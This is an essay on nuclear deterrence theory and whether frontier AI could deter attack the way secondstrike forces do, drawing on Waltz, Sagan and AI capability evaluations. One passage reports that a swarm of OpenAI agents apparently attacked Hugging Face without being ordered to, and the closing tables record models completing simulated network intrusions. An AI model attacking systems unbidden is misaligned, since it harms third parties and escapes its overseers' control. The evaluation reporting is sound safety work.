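# Can frontier AI deter attack the way secure nuclear second-strike forces do?

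## How a secure second-strike force deters, and what proliferation optimists concluded

Deterrence is the use of a threat to persuade someone not to attack, or more broadly not to upset the status quo. Scholars developed the theory mostly between about 1960 and 1990, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each devastate the other with nuclear weapons, to understand what would keep either from starting a war. Their standard answer was a secure second-strike force, meaning nuclear forces that can survive a surprise attack and still inflict devastating retaliation. A government facing such a force can expect to be devastated if it attacks, however successful its first strike is.

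Some political scientists, usually called proliferation optimists, argued that if secure second-strike forces kept two superpowers at peace, they should keep other pairs of rivals at peace too, and the slow spread of nuclear weapons should make war less likely. Whether advanced artificial intelligence could also make attack too dangerous to try depends on which features of nuclear forces deter attack.

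### Punishment, denial and defence

According to *Deterrence theory* (2010), a review of the field, to deter an attack a state must persuade the potential attacker that it has an effective military capability, that it could impose unacceptable costs, and that it would carry out its threat if the attack came. None of these requires the state to be able to stop the attack.

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international politics and the best-known proliferation optimist, contrasted purely deterrent and purely defensive strategies. The message of a deterrent strategy is "Although we are defenceless, if you attack we will punish you", and by more than the attack could gain. Second-strike nuclear forces serve this strategy. The message of a defensive strategy is that we cannot strike back, but our defences are so strong that "you will dash yourself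 to pieces against them". Waltz's example was the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built against Germany before the Second World War.

Waltz used "deterrence" only for the threat to punish. Most later writers distinguish deterrence by punishment, which discourages an attack by threatening harm that outweighs whatever the attack would gain, from deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it likely to fail. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites the political scientist John Mearsheimer's descriptions of the two: punishment often involves threatening to destroy much of an opponent's population and industry, while denial requires convincing the opponent that he will not reach his goals on the battlefield. Denial discourages an attack beforehand through a visible ability to defend, whereas defence means fighting the attack off.

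Deterrence by denial depends on how the defender's forces compare with the attacker's, so a new weapon or a clever plan on either side can upset it. Deterrence by punishment can work even if the defender would lose the war. Before nuclear weapons, a state generally had to beat an enemy's army to do great harm to its society. Thomas Schelling, the economist and strategist whom Waltz quotes on this point, wrote that victory was no longer "a prerequisite for hurting the enemy".

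### First strike and second strike

A first strike is the opening nuclear attack of a war, and a second strike is the victim's retaliation with whatever forces survive. A disarming first strike aims to destroy the opponent's retaliatory forces before the opponent can use them.

In the 1950s many Americans thought deterrence meant matching the enemy's weapons. Albert Wohlstetter attacked that idea in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He pointed out that one outmoded atomic bomb dropped from an obsolete bomber might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles, so the number of weapons before an attack is a poor guide to how many would survive it. Deterrence depends on the ability to strike second. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* defined this as the ability to strike back even after a well-coordinated surprise attack, and warned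 that unprotected missiles at fixed overseas bases would probably not meet that standard.

Survival matters because vulnerable forces give each side a reason to attack first. Suppose two hostile states each keep all their bombers on a few open airfields. Whichever attacks first destroys the other's bombers and escapes retaliation, while whichever waits may lose everything. Even if neither wants a war, each has a reason to attack if it suspects the other is thinking the same way. If both states instead keep part of their forces on submarines that the other cannot find, a surprise attack still destroys the airfields but doesn't prevent retaliation, so attacking first no longer makes a state safe. Waiting also becomes safe, because a state that receives an alarming report can hold its fire until it knows whether the report is true.

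Wohlstetter's fears for the American force did not last. Minuteman land-based missiles and Polaris submarine missiles entered service from 1960 onward, and together with dispersed bombers they could survive a Soviet attack and retaliate (The Defense Post, 2024). By the time Waltz was writing, far more warheads would survive an attack than the United States needed to retaliate. He cited an estimate that the best Soviet attack of the mid-1980s, launched at the worst moment for the United States, would leave it with about 6,400 warheads. About 1,000 warheads, the load of some six submarines, could destroy roughly three quarters of Soviet industrial targets.

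Secure second-strike forces deter pre-emptive attacks better than preventive ones. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes its rival is about to strike, and a rival's survivable force removes most of the reason to do so. A state attacks preventively when it expects the rival to be stronger later, so the dangerous period comes before the rival's force exists. The United States and the Soviet Union both considered preventive strikes against China's young nuclear programme, and Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear facility in June 1981. Waltz thought such attacks had poor prospects, since a country can rebuild after anything short of devastation or occupation, and an attacker who waits too long can no longer be sure that the victim has no bomb. He expected the Israeli strike to make Arab governments more determined and more secretive.

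Waltz set three physical requirements for a good deterrent force: part of it must appear able to survive an attack and strike back, the force's survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm, and it must be impossible to set the weapons off by accident or without authority.

To deter, enough of a second-strike force must survive to do unacceptable damage, which is harm so great that no gain from attacking could be worth it. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, defined unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union as the loss of a fifth to a fourth of its population and half to two thirds of its industry. Waltz called such figures absurdly high. For most attackers on most occasions, losing a few cities would be unacceptable. He asked whether Libya would try to destroy Israel's nuclear weapons at the risk of two surviving bombs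 falling on Tripoli and Benghazi. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles on the island but would not guarantee all of them. That would be an excellent result against conventional weapons, but the remaining tenth of a nuclear force could still do unacceptable damage.

Suppose an attacker gains *G* if there is no retaliation and loses *L* if there is, and let *p* be the chance of retaliation. The attacker expects to gain only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently if *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is about as large as the gain, as it might be in a limited conventional war, this threshold is about one half. If the loss is 99 times the gain, a one per cent chance of retaliation is enough to cancel the expected gain.

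### Would anyone carry out the threat?

An old difficulty with deterrence is that retaliation cannot undo the damage of an attack and may well bring more. *Deterrence theory* models this as a game between a Challenger and a Defender. The Challenger either leaves the status quo alone or attacks. If it attacks, the Defender either concedes or fights back, and fighting back means a war that both regard as the worst possible outcome. Once attacked, the Defender therefore does better to concede. The Challenger can foresee this, so it attacks, and deterrence fails however many weapons the Defender has.

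Theorists have proposed several solutions. The Defender can bind itself in advance so that it can no longer back down, but the threat still rests on an act it would have good reason to avoid when the time came. Schelling proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state takes steps that raise the risk of an accidental nuclear war instead of threatening to start one deliberately. The review casts doubt on this idea because the standard example of an accidental great-power war is 1914, and historical research has found little evidence that events then slipped out of control. This weakens the idea but does not refute it. Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour drop the assumption that war is everyone's worst outcome. On their account, a threat is credible when the Defender would rather fight than give in, which varies between defenders.

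Waltz thought theorists should have focused on the attacker rather than the victim. An attacker is deterred if it cannot rule out retaliation, and no government can risk its cities on the assumption that the other side will stay calm and calculating after a nuclear attack. Doubt about the victim's will, like doubt about whether its missiles would survive, still leaves some chance of retaliation. That chance is enough to deter only when the possible loss is enormous. If the threatened harm were moderate, a small chance of suffering it would not stop anyone, and the Defender's reluctance to retaliate would matter a great deal.

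### The case for slow spread

With these pieces in place, Waltz's argument runs as follows.

1. Nuclear weapons make the cost of war frighteningly high, and states act with more care when the expected costs are high. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s expecting an easy victory. Kennedy and Khrushchev, in 1962, could not expect one.
2. The closer a state comes to a large gain at a nuclear rival's expense, the more surely it invites retaliation. Only small gains are safe to pursue, and small gains are seldom worth a war.
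3. A state that relies on deterrence does not need extra territory as a buffer, as a state relying on conventional defence in depth does. That removes one of the main reasons for wars of conquest.
4. A state defending its own land ordinarily cares more about the outcome than a state trying to take it. Would-be attackers know this, and it makes the defender's threat easier to believe.
5. Relative strength is easier to judge, and errors in judging it matter less. Rivals with conventional forces often misjudge who would win. With nuclear forces a leader needs to know only that some warheads would arrive, and new models on one side do not make the other side's missiles obsolete, since missiles do not have to fight each other.
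6. New nuclear states will face the same dangers and feel the same constraints as the old ones. The slow spread of nuclear weapons therefore makes war less likely.

Waltz held that the slow spread of nuclear weapons was better than either no spread or rapid spread, because states need time to learn what the weapons prevent them from doing. He also thought that deterrence protects what is unmistakably a state's own but does little for disputed territory, so Israel would have to keep fighting for the West Bank by conventional means whatever weapons it held.

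He also distinguished forces for deterring war from forces for fighting it. A war-fighting advantage improves the odds of winning, so each side has to compare its forces with the other's and try to stay ahead, which makes arms races hard to avoid. A deterrent force only has to be able to do unacceptable damage after being attacked, and extra weapons beyond that add nothing. The argument for slow spread applies to weapons that states hold for deterrence, so it would not apply to a technology used mainly to win wars, however destructive.

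Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied in *More Will Be Worse* that the biases, inflexible routines and parochial interests of professional military organisations are likely to cause deterrence failures and deliberate or accidental war unless civilians control those organisations firmly. *Nuclear Dangers in South Asia* (Sagan, 2004) cites two incidents as evidence. The commander of an Indian army exercise in 1986–87 apparently designed it to provoke Pakistan and so create a pretext for destroying its nuclear programme. Just before the nuclear tests of May 1998, Pakistan's prime minister received a false warning of an imminent air strike.

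Another objection applies even if the forces are secure and well run. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of a later edition of the debate between the two men, points out that wars often have no clear attacker. In 1939 Britain and Germany each hoped the other would back down over Poland. If both sides in such a dispute have secure nuclear forces, and each believes the other will give way before risking destruction, the side more willing to take that risk wins, which rewards recklessness. This objection most weakens the fourth premise, which requires both sides to agree about who is defending what.

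The historical record only partly fits the theory. No two nuclear powers had fought a general war when Waltz wrote, and he thought the weapons were much of the reason. But the same review notes that Soviet foreign policy hardened after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, and that American leaders accepted a confrontation over Cuba knowing it could lead to general war. *Deterrence theory* adds evidence that non-nuclear opponents of nuclear powers do not appear to behave more cautiously. Secure nuclear forces seem to make leaders more careful about attacking one another directly, but Waltz seems to have claimed too much when he extended this to their conduct in general.

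### Frontier AI and the four conditions

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, analyse intelligence or plan operations without a separate design for each task. Developers train a model by using computers to adjust a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies or steals that file has the model. To use it, they also need compute, which is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models.

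A state's frontier AI does not resemble a missile in a submarine, but to deter attack by punishment it would have to serve the same function as a second-strike force. For it to do so, four conditions would have to hold.

1. **The consequences are clear.** Leaders can foresee before a war roughly what retaliation would do to them, which is the source of the caution that some writers call the crystal ball effect.
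2. **The harm gets through and is ruinous.** The target cannot block or blunt the retaliation, and the damage is unacceptable. If it were merely serious, an attacker could reasonably accept a small chance of suffering it.
3. **The force survives attack.** Enough of it remains after the best available first strike to retaliate, without having to act on an early and possibly false alarm.
4. **The threat is believable.** The attacker cannot safely assume that the victim, with its own losses already suffered, would decide to do nothing.

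## Whether the consequences of AI conflict can be foreseen clearly

Retaliation can restrain only leaders who can picture it beforehand. The idea of a crystal ball effect emerged at Harvard in the early 1980s, when many Americans thought a nuclear war was close. Harvard's president, Derek Bok, asked five professors and a graduate student, Scott Sagan, who later opposed Waltz in the debate over proliferation, to analyse the danger. They wrote *Living with Nuclear Weapons* (1983), which, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *Samuel Huntington*, laid out the facts for citizens who wanted to think through the problem themselves.

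One of the professors, Joseph Nye, used the image in his book *Nuclear Ethics* (1986) and restated it as a thought experiment in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023). If the leaders of August 1914 had looked into a crystal ball and seen 1918, with tens of millions dead, four empires destroyed and themselves off their thrones, they might not have gone to war. Nuclear weapons give every leader that kind of view because the consequences of using them are so clearly devastating.

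The leaders of 1914 mainly misjudged how much damage the war would do. Germany expected France and Russia to fight back, but the political scientist John Mueller notes in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that many people then believed the attacker had the advantage and the war would be short and decisive. Waltz, as quoted in an E-International Relations essay, wrote that "in a conventional world, one is uncertain about winning or losing", whereas in a nuclear world the uncertainty is about survival. A leader who is unsure of winning may still think the odds are good enough to attack, but that is much harder to think when survival is in doubt.

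People did not need special training to see the idea of nuclear deterrence. According to a lecture in The New York Review of Books, the first people to have it were not nuclear or military experts. The lecture cites a conference at the University of Chicago about six weeks after Hiroshima, where the forty-six people invited included scientists, economists, sociologists and government officials.

Leaders can foresee the consequences of nuclear war clearly without being able to predict them exactly. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, quoted by the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983), wrote that a very large nuclear war would have "absolutely unpredictable consequences, with the uncertainties tending toward the worse". Waltz, in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990), rejected the belief that a breakdown of deterrence would mean Armageddon. They disagreed about how much of civilisation would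 be left, but a leader who accepted either view would still expect to lose cities. Leaders can therefore foresee a minimum loss, which is already greater than almost any prize is worth.

### How clarity about the harm makes up for doubt about retaliation

A leader considering an attack has to estimate how severe retaliation would be and how likely it is. Nuclear weapons make only the severity clear. Estimates of the likelihood have always varied widely. The English writer C. P. Snow claimed in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty", but no such war occurred. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, though he did not necessarily mean an unlimited nuclear war.

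Better data would not settle the matter. Nye argues that the chance of nuclear war is unlike the chance of heads on repeated coin tosses because people react to what happened last time. War was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had brought it so close in 1962 and frightened the leaders on both sides.

Deterrence can work despite this ignorance because, as Waltz argued, even a small chance of an enormous loss is enough to deter an attacker. The examples below use invented numbers to show when this argument holds and when it fails. For simplicity, the attacker in each example gains 100 and keeps it whatever happens. The threat then deters if the probability of retaliation, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is greater than 100.

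| Threat and who is judging it | Chance of retaliation | Loss if it comes | Expected loss | Does attack look profitable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, cautious adviser | 5% | 10,000 | 500 | No |
| Nuclear, optimistic adviser | 1.25% | 10,000 | 125 | No |
| AI, cautious adviser | 50% | 1,000 | 500 | No |
| AI, adviser optimistic about the chance only | 12.5% | 1,000 | 125 | No |
| AI, adviser optimistic about chance and loss | 12.5% | 300 | 37.5 | Yes, by 62.5 |

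The cautious advisers expect the same loss from either threat, and the optimists cut the chance of retaliation by a factor of four in both cases. As long as everyone agrees on the loss, both threats deter. The AI threat fails when the optimists also cut the loss from 1,000 to 300. They can do this without being foolish if a respectable expert thinks the rival's AI would do about a third of the damage that others fear.

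The same cut in the loss would make the nuclear threat fail too, since 1.25% of 3,000 is also 37.5. The nuclear threat still deters because no adviser can credibly argue that the loss would be that small. Clarity about the harm can therefore make up for much of the doubt about retaliation, but only while the harm is both enormous and undisputed. If the probability of retaliation and the size of the loss are both open to dispute, an attacker can underestimate both, and the two errors multiply.

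### No Hiroshima for AI

People could picture the consequences of nuclear war because they had seen the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the bombs' effect was instantaneous and visible to all, and Japan's surrender followed swiftly. Even a very powerful AI might not have such an immediate effect. Technologies with many uses, such as electricity and the internet, took years or decades to spread through economies, and how well a state could absorb them often mattered more than whether it had invented them.

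AI retaliation is harder to picture than a missile strike. A warhead's damage depends on its yield and where it lands, and hardly at all on the skill of the officer who launches it. The damage a state could do with an AI model depends on both how good the model is and whether the state's forces have learned to use it. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, made this point to OpenAI researchers when he compared a military that cannot assimilate AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. A rival that knew everything about the model could still misjudge the threat if it didn't know how well the state's forces could use it.

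The beginning of the threat would be hard to see as well. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe the result until they saw corroborating intelligence. The Modern War Institute expects no equivalent of those filters for the first superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses people at every intellectual task, and it thinks people may recognise such a system only gradually. (The same difficulty faces any state that hopes to sabotage a rival's project in time.)

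Danzig's remark comes from interviews with senior national security leaders reported in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026). None of the interviewees was confident that they could predict how AI would affect relations between states. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and claims that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". The paper describes equally wide disagreement on narrower questions. Microsoft's chief executive has spoken of compressing the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, while the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think AI might slow science by helping researchers get good predictions from wrong theories. An AI company has some interest in making its product sound strategically decisive, which makes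 OpenAI's admission of this much uncertainty more credible.

Another interviewee said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." A crystal ball would supply something close to that visceral belief. Leaders after 1945 did not need to understand the physics of nuclear weapons, because they had photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

The nearest thing to a public demonstration of an AI attack so far is small by comparison. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI concluded that a swarm of its own agents had likely attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The incident shows that AI agents can break into a real firm without being ordered to, but it does not show a government what losing a war to them would be like.

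Uncertainty about the consequences may well deter a cautious leader. If some serious people think that advanced AI could end the human race, such a leader might treat an attack on an AI power as too dangerous because nobody can say what would follow. But deterrence has to work on the leaders who most want to attack, and they have the most reason to pick a low estimate. As the table shows, Sakharov's uncertainty ran from ruin to something worse than ruin, so every adviser's estimate gave a reason not to attack. Shanahan's runs from extinction to a failed sum, which lets a leader choose the expert who suits him.

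### Measuring what a model can do

If a state cannot demonstrate its AI the way a test demonstrates a bomb, it might at least publish measurements of the AI's capabilities. But developers and independent testers often cannot agree on what a model can do.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR gave three inconsistent time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and described the figures as not robust. It had warned in May that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A foreign general staff reading METR's results could therefore defend more than one estimate of the model's ability, though these measurement problems don't suggest that the model is weak.

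The ARC Prize Foundation met a different problem in September 2026, when the score of GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working context. The foundation published both scores on the same day. It treats the first as the fair comparison with other models, which is reasonable for judging which model is better. A state worried about what an attacker could do with Astra would care more about the second, since the attacker would use whatever harness worked best.

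What a model can do also depends partly on how much its owner is willing to spend on computing for a given problem. Pruet and colleagues note that models can now reason for longer before they respond, and that many tasks that are impossible at low effort become possible with enough computing power. Outsiders may not know how much the owner would spend, and the owner may not have tried the most expensive settings.

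None of these tests measures harm. Nuclear designers could detonate a weapon in a desert, measure the yield and work out the effect on a city of known size. It is much harder to infer from a puzzle score how much damage an AI could do to a defended country in wartime, and nobody has a good formula for it. Better tests would narrow the dispute over capability but would not settle the dispute over loss, which matters most in the table.

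People disagree about how quickly this could change. If AI improves gradually as developers add resources, as people who see AI as a "normal technology" expect, rivals could watch its effects accumulate and slowly form a shared understanding of the danger. If capability jumps, leaders could learn little about next year's threat from today's measurements. Pruet and colleagues give the example of military traps, such as a tempting move whose bad consequences appear only several decisions later. A planner may fall into the trap because it looks one decision too few ahead. A small improvement in planning could therefore matter a great deal or not at all, depending on whether it lets the planner see the trap.

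### Reveal or conceal

A state could try to make the consequences of AI conflict clear by showing its rivals what its AI can do, but it would face a problem. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) introduces this problem through the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, but has not yet told anyone. The machine guarantees retaliation but deters nobody because its existence is secret. Henry Kissinger defined deterrence as capability multiplied by will multiplied by the opponent's belief in both, as *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) recalls. If belief is zero, deterrence is zero, however large the other two are.

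The film's government could have announced its machine without losing any military advantage. Real governments often can't do the same, because some capabilities, unlike tanks, stop working once the enemy learns of them. Green and Long call these clandestine capabilities. In the 1960s, the United States could track Soviet missile submarines, but its leaders kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would find countermeasures, such as quieter submarines. A spy ring then gave the secret away, the Soviet Union did find countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability.

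Cyber attack is an especially bad case, because a capability that a state has to conceal in order to use cannot easily deter. Suppose a state's AI has found a hole in the software that runs a rival's power grid. The rival will close the hole if the state describes it, and may suspect a bluff if the state says only that it could turn off the lights. Turning them off would be convincing, but it would also be an attack, and the engineers who restored the power would look for the cause. Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, summed up his department's policy in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

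Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if it can potentially be duplicated and if they doubt that the rival can respond with countermeasures. Two American decisions from the 1980s fit this pattern. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had an electronic warfare programme, CANOPY WING, for interfering with Soviet military command. The United States kept it secret because the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. But when Soviet air defence shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to expose Moscow's lies about it. The intercepts were useful but not unique, and changing every radio procedure and code would have been expensive for a slow-moving Soviet bureaucracy.

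An AI model that can easily find software holes can find another after the first is closed, so its owner loses less by revealing one in a demonstration. But software is usually quicker to fix than a submarine fleet, and a rival with a good model can search its own systems for the remaining holes. Which effect is larger would depend on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and a demonstration would probably make defenders work faster.

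Holmes argues that a state can show what a weapon achieves while withholding the technical details, which would soften the dilemma. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union learn that stealth was real while feeding it misleading information about how it worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system able to counter stealth. Green and Long say only that this "may have bolstered deterrence", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. An AI power could try something similar by demonstrating its model on its own test systems in front of foreign observers. The observers would learn that the model is good at breaking into systems, but not whether it could break into theirs or what would follow if it did.

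Displaying capabilities also invites fakery. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak's example of Soviet warships, which looked invincible because they carried their missiles, guns and antennae on the upper decks. American ships were better but looked dull because their missiles were inside the hull, so observers who went by appearance misjudged the naval balance. A benchmark score that a company chose to publish could mislead in the same way, and a rival that knows this will discount it.

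Secrecy can leave even a state's own leaders unable to foresee what its weapons would do. Green and Long report that many participants in American war games lack clearance for the most secret programmes, so the organisers ask them to trust that certain capabilities exist and will work. One participant called these capabilities "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that a weapon too secret to practise with may perform badly when it is used. Governments that kept their best AI systems this secret would be threatening others with capabilities they had not properly tested.

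AI may also change how long secrets last. Pruet and colleagues leave open whether models will be able to infer protected information from public information. They add that discoveries made inside a small data centre might be essentially impossible for an adversary to see. If both happen, states would struggle more to protect existing secrets but could hide new discoveries more easily, and neither change would show a rival clearly what retaliation to expect.

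### Was nuclear war ever that clear?

Nuclear weapons themselves may not have met the standard of clear foresight applied here to AI. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, have argued that better sensors and more accurate weapons make a disarming first strike more feasible than the standard theory allows. A leader who believed that of his own forces could look into the crystal ball and see victory. Nye has a different worry, that crystal balls can be "shattered by accident or sloppy handling". Nuclear weapons deter only if there is some prospect of their use, but the greater that prospect, the greater the danger of an accident. Even leaders who foresee the consequences clearly can therefore start a nuclear war unintentionally.

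The essay in E-International Relations goes further and claims that nuclear powers were willing to wage nuclear war despite the certainty of retaliation. It cites the crises over the Chinese offshore islands in 1958, Berlin in 1958–59 and Cuba in 1962. None of them ended in a nuclear exchange, so they are better evidence that leaders would risk nuclear war than that they would accept it. Their willingness to take that risk still counts against the theory. In a history of the Cuban crisis quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), James Blight and David Welch found that the hawks among Kennedy's advisers backed whichever course was most likely to get the missiles out, "whether or not it ran a small risk of disaster", while the doves backed whichever made disaster least likely. Both groups could foresee the same consequences, but a small chance of catastrophe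 did not deter the hawks.

Nye's answer comes from the same crisis. Researchers at Harvard interviewed participants on its twenty-fifth anniversary. The United States had massive nuclear superiority in 1962, so Kennedy had as much reason as any leader to foresee victory. According to Nye, even the slightest prospect of nuclear war deterred him, and he settled for a compromise that included quietly removing American missiles from Turkey.

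This is good evidence against the idea that superiority cancels the crystal ball effect. It is weaker evidence that tiny probabilities deter, because Kennedy himself thought the chance of war was far from tiny. Clarity about nuclear war seems to have restrained Kennedy but not all of his advisers, so a good deal depended on who was president. Nuclear clarity is therefore imperfect, but even the hawks could not argue that a nuclear war would not be so bad. Their mistake, if they made one, was to neglect a small probability of it.

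Mueller's objection is more radical, since he doubts that the prospect of nuclear destruction was needed for deterrence at all. In his view, states are deterred by the belief that a conflict will escalate to something intolerable, and the details of the final punishment matter much less. A jump from the fiftieth floor is more terrifying to think about than one from the fifth, but anyone who finds life even slightly satisfying will avoid both. The Second World War killed some 50 million people and annihilated the three regimes that brought it about, and Mueller thinks the prospect of repeating it would have restrained the superpowers without nuclear weapons. Opponents who did not expect escalation fought nuclear powers anyway, as in Korea, Vietnam and the Falklands.

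If Mueller is right, AI could deter attack without threatening anything as bad as nuclear war, so long as leaders were sure that attacking an AI power would lead to something they could not bear. But his own case rests on a demonstration as vivid as Hiroshima, and no leader has yet seen AI bring down a country. Stalin had good reason to fear American industry. During the war it had sent his country 409,526 trucks, 1,966 locomotives and more than half a pound of food a day for every Soviet soldier, and he had seen what it could do to Germany and Japan.

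## Whether AI retaliation would get through and do ruinous harm

A threat based on industrial strength can frighten a leader but still leave him ways to try to defeat it. Stalin had reason to fear American industry, but in a war soon after 1945, Soviet fighters could have shot down American bombers, and a quick conquest of Western Europe might have decided the war before American factories were back at full production.

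The political scientist Richard Harknett uses the term "contestable costs" for threatened harm that the target can hope to block, blunt or outfight. James Wirtz uses the idea in *How Does Nuclear Deterrence Differ from Conventional Deterrence?* (2018) to explain why conventional threats so often fail to deter. A state that threatens conventional retaliation has to fight through the enemy's forces to carry it out. Each side can hope to make the most of its own weapons while disrupting the other's, which in Harknett's words "makes war a tempting roll of the dice". The total amount of destruction matters less than whether the attacker thinks he can avoid it or delay it long enough to win.

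Wirtz gives several examples of leaders who thought so. Saddam Hussein told the American ambassador in 1990 that Americans lacked the will to suffer 10,000 casualties a day. Japanese officials expected Washington to negotiate after Pearl Harbor. Hitler attacked in the west once he believed that fast armoured thrusts would make the French and British collapse, and France was out of the war in about six weeks. Hitler was right about France, while Saddam and the Japanese were wrong about America, but nobody could have proved beforehand who was right, because only a battle settles how two conventional forces compare.

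The damage from a nuclear attack is very hard to prevent or limit. Wirtz notes that half the people within five miles of a one-megaton air burst would die promptly, and that a defender can do almost nothing about this once the weapon has gone off. Defences might stop some warheads, but a single one that gets through can make them pointless. In the 1960s, American planners calculated that 440 equivalent megatons would do the damage they wanted to threaten. They then gave the bombers, land-based missiles and submarines each enough weapons to deliver that amount alone after a Soviet first strike.

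The difference also affects how weapons age. Waltz gives the example of the British battleship *Dreadnought*, whose guns' range and power made older battleships obsolete in 1906, because battleships have to fight each other. Missiles don't, and Waltz quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote that "weapons that do not have to fight their like" do not become useless when newer and better types appear. An old missile that survives an attack can still destroy a city. Waltz allows one exception, a breakthrough in defence against ballistic missiles, since missiles would then have to overcome an opposing weapon.

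Contestable threats can still be more believable than nuclear ones in minor disputes. Few people would believe that a state would answer a small border incident with nuclear weapons, but Wirtz points out that conventional retaliation is in proportion to many more disputes. AI retaliation that did limited harm might therefore be a believable answer to limited attacks. To deter attack the way a second-strike force does, though, it would have to deter an attacker who stands to gain a great deal.

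### Whether AI has to fight its like

Leads in AI have been short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held it in turn. The median time at the top was about seven weeks, and no model stayed there for 100 days.

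This count is of models, so it is weak evidence about rivalry between states. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI's o1 took the lead from o1-mini, another OpenAI model. Some changes at the top are smaller than the margin of error, and Epoch AI says that counting only the statistically significant ones would moderately lengthen several leads. Models from American companies held the six longest leads. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, a Chinese model released in May 2026, scored 153.2 on the index, about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier. By then the leading model scored 161.3. So the gap between American and Chinese developers looks steadier than the gap between one model and the next, although half a year is still a short time to turn an advantage into a weapon.

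Frequent new models alone don't make it possible for a rival to block AI retaliation. Missile designs improved throughout the Cold War, and the older missiles still deterred attack. Whether a rival can block retaliation depends on whether its better model stops the older model from doing what it could do before.

For most uses of AI in war, falling behind a rival's AI would probably weaken a state's ability to retaliate. A state that planned to retaliate by breaking into a rival's power companies would rely on flaws in their software, and a rival with a better model could find and fix those flaws first. A state that relied on AI-guided drones would face AI-guided interceptors. In both cases the retaliating AI has to get past another AI, much as Waltz's battleships had to fight other battleships. How much falling behind would matter depends on the kind of retaliation, and there is most evidence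 about cyberattack.

### Cyberattack on infrastructure

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges for models to break into. The table shows how often models completed the whole attack on three ranges in 2026.

| Range | Model | When AISI reported it | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended company network) | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April | 3 of 10 |
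| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (includes industrial control systems) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

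The Last Ones is a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The early version of Mythos Preview failed on the Cooling Tower range, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial machinery. The newer version completed both ranges, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

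Both ranges were easier to attack than a real target. Mythos Preview started with access to the network, faced no active defenders or defensive software, and was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had got it inside the network, and declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

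Zero Energy was a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no planted route in. Both Astra models solved it in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts in the table and reports that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

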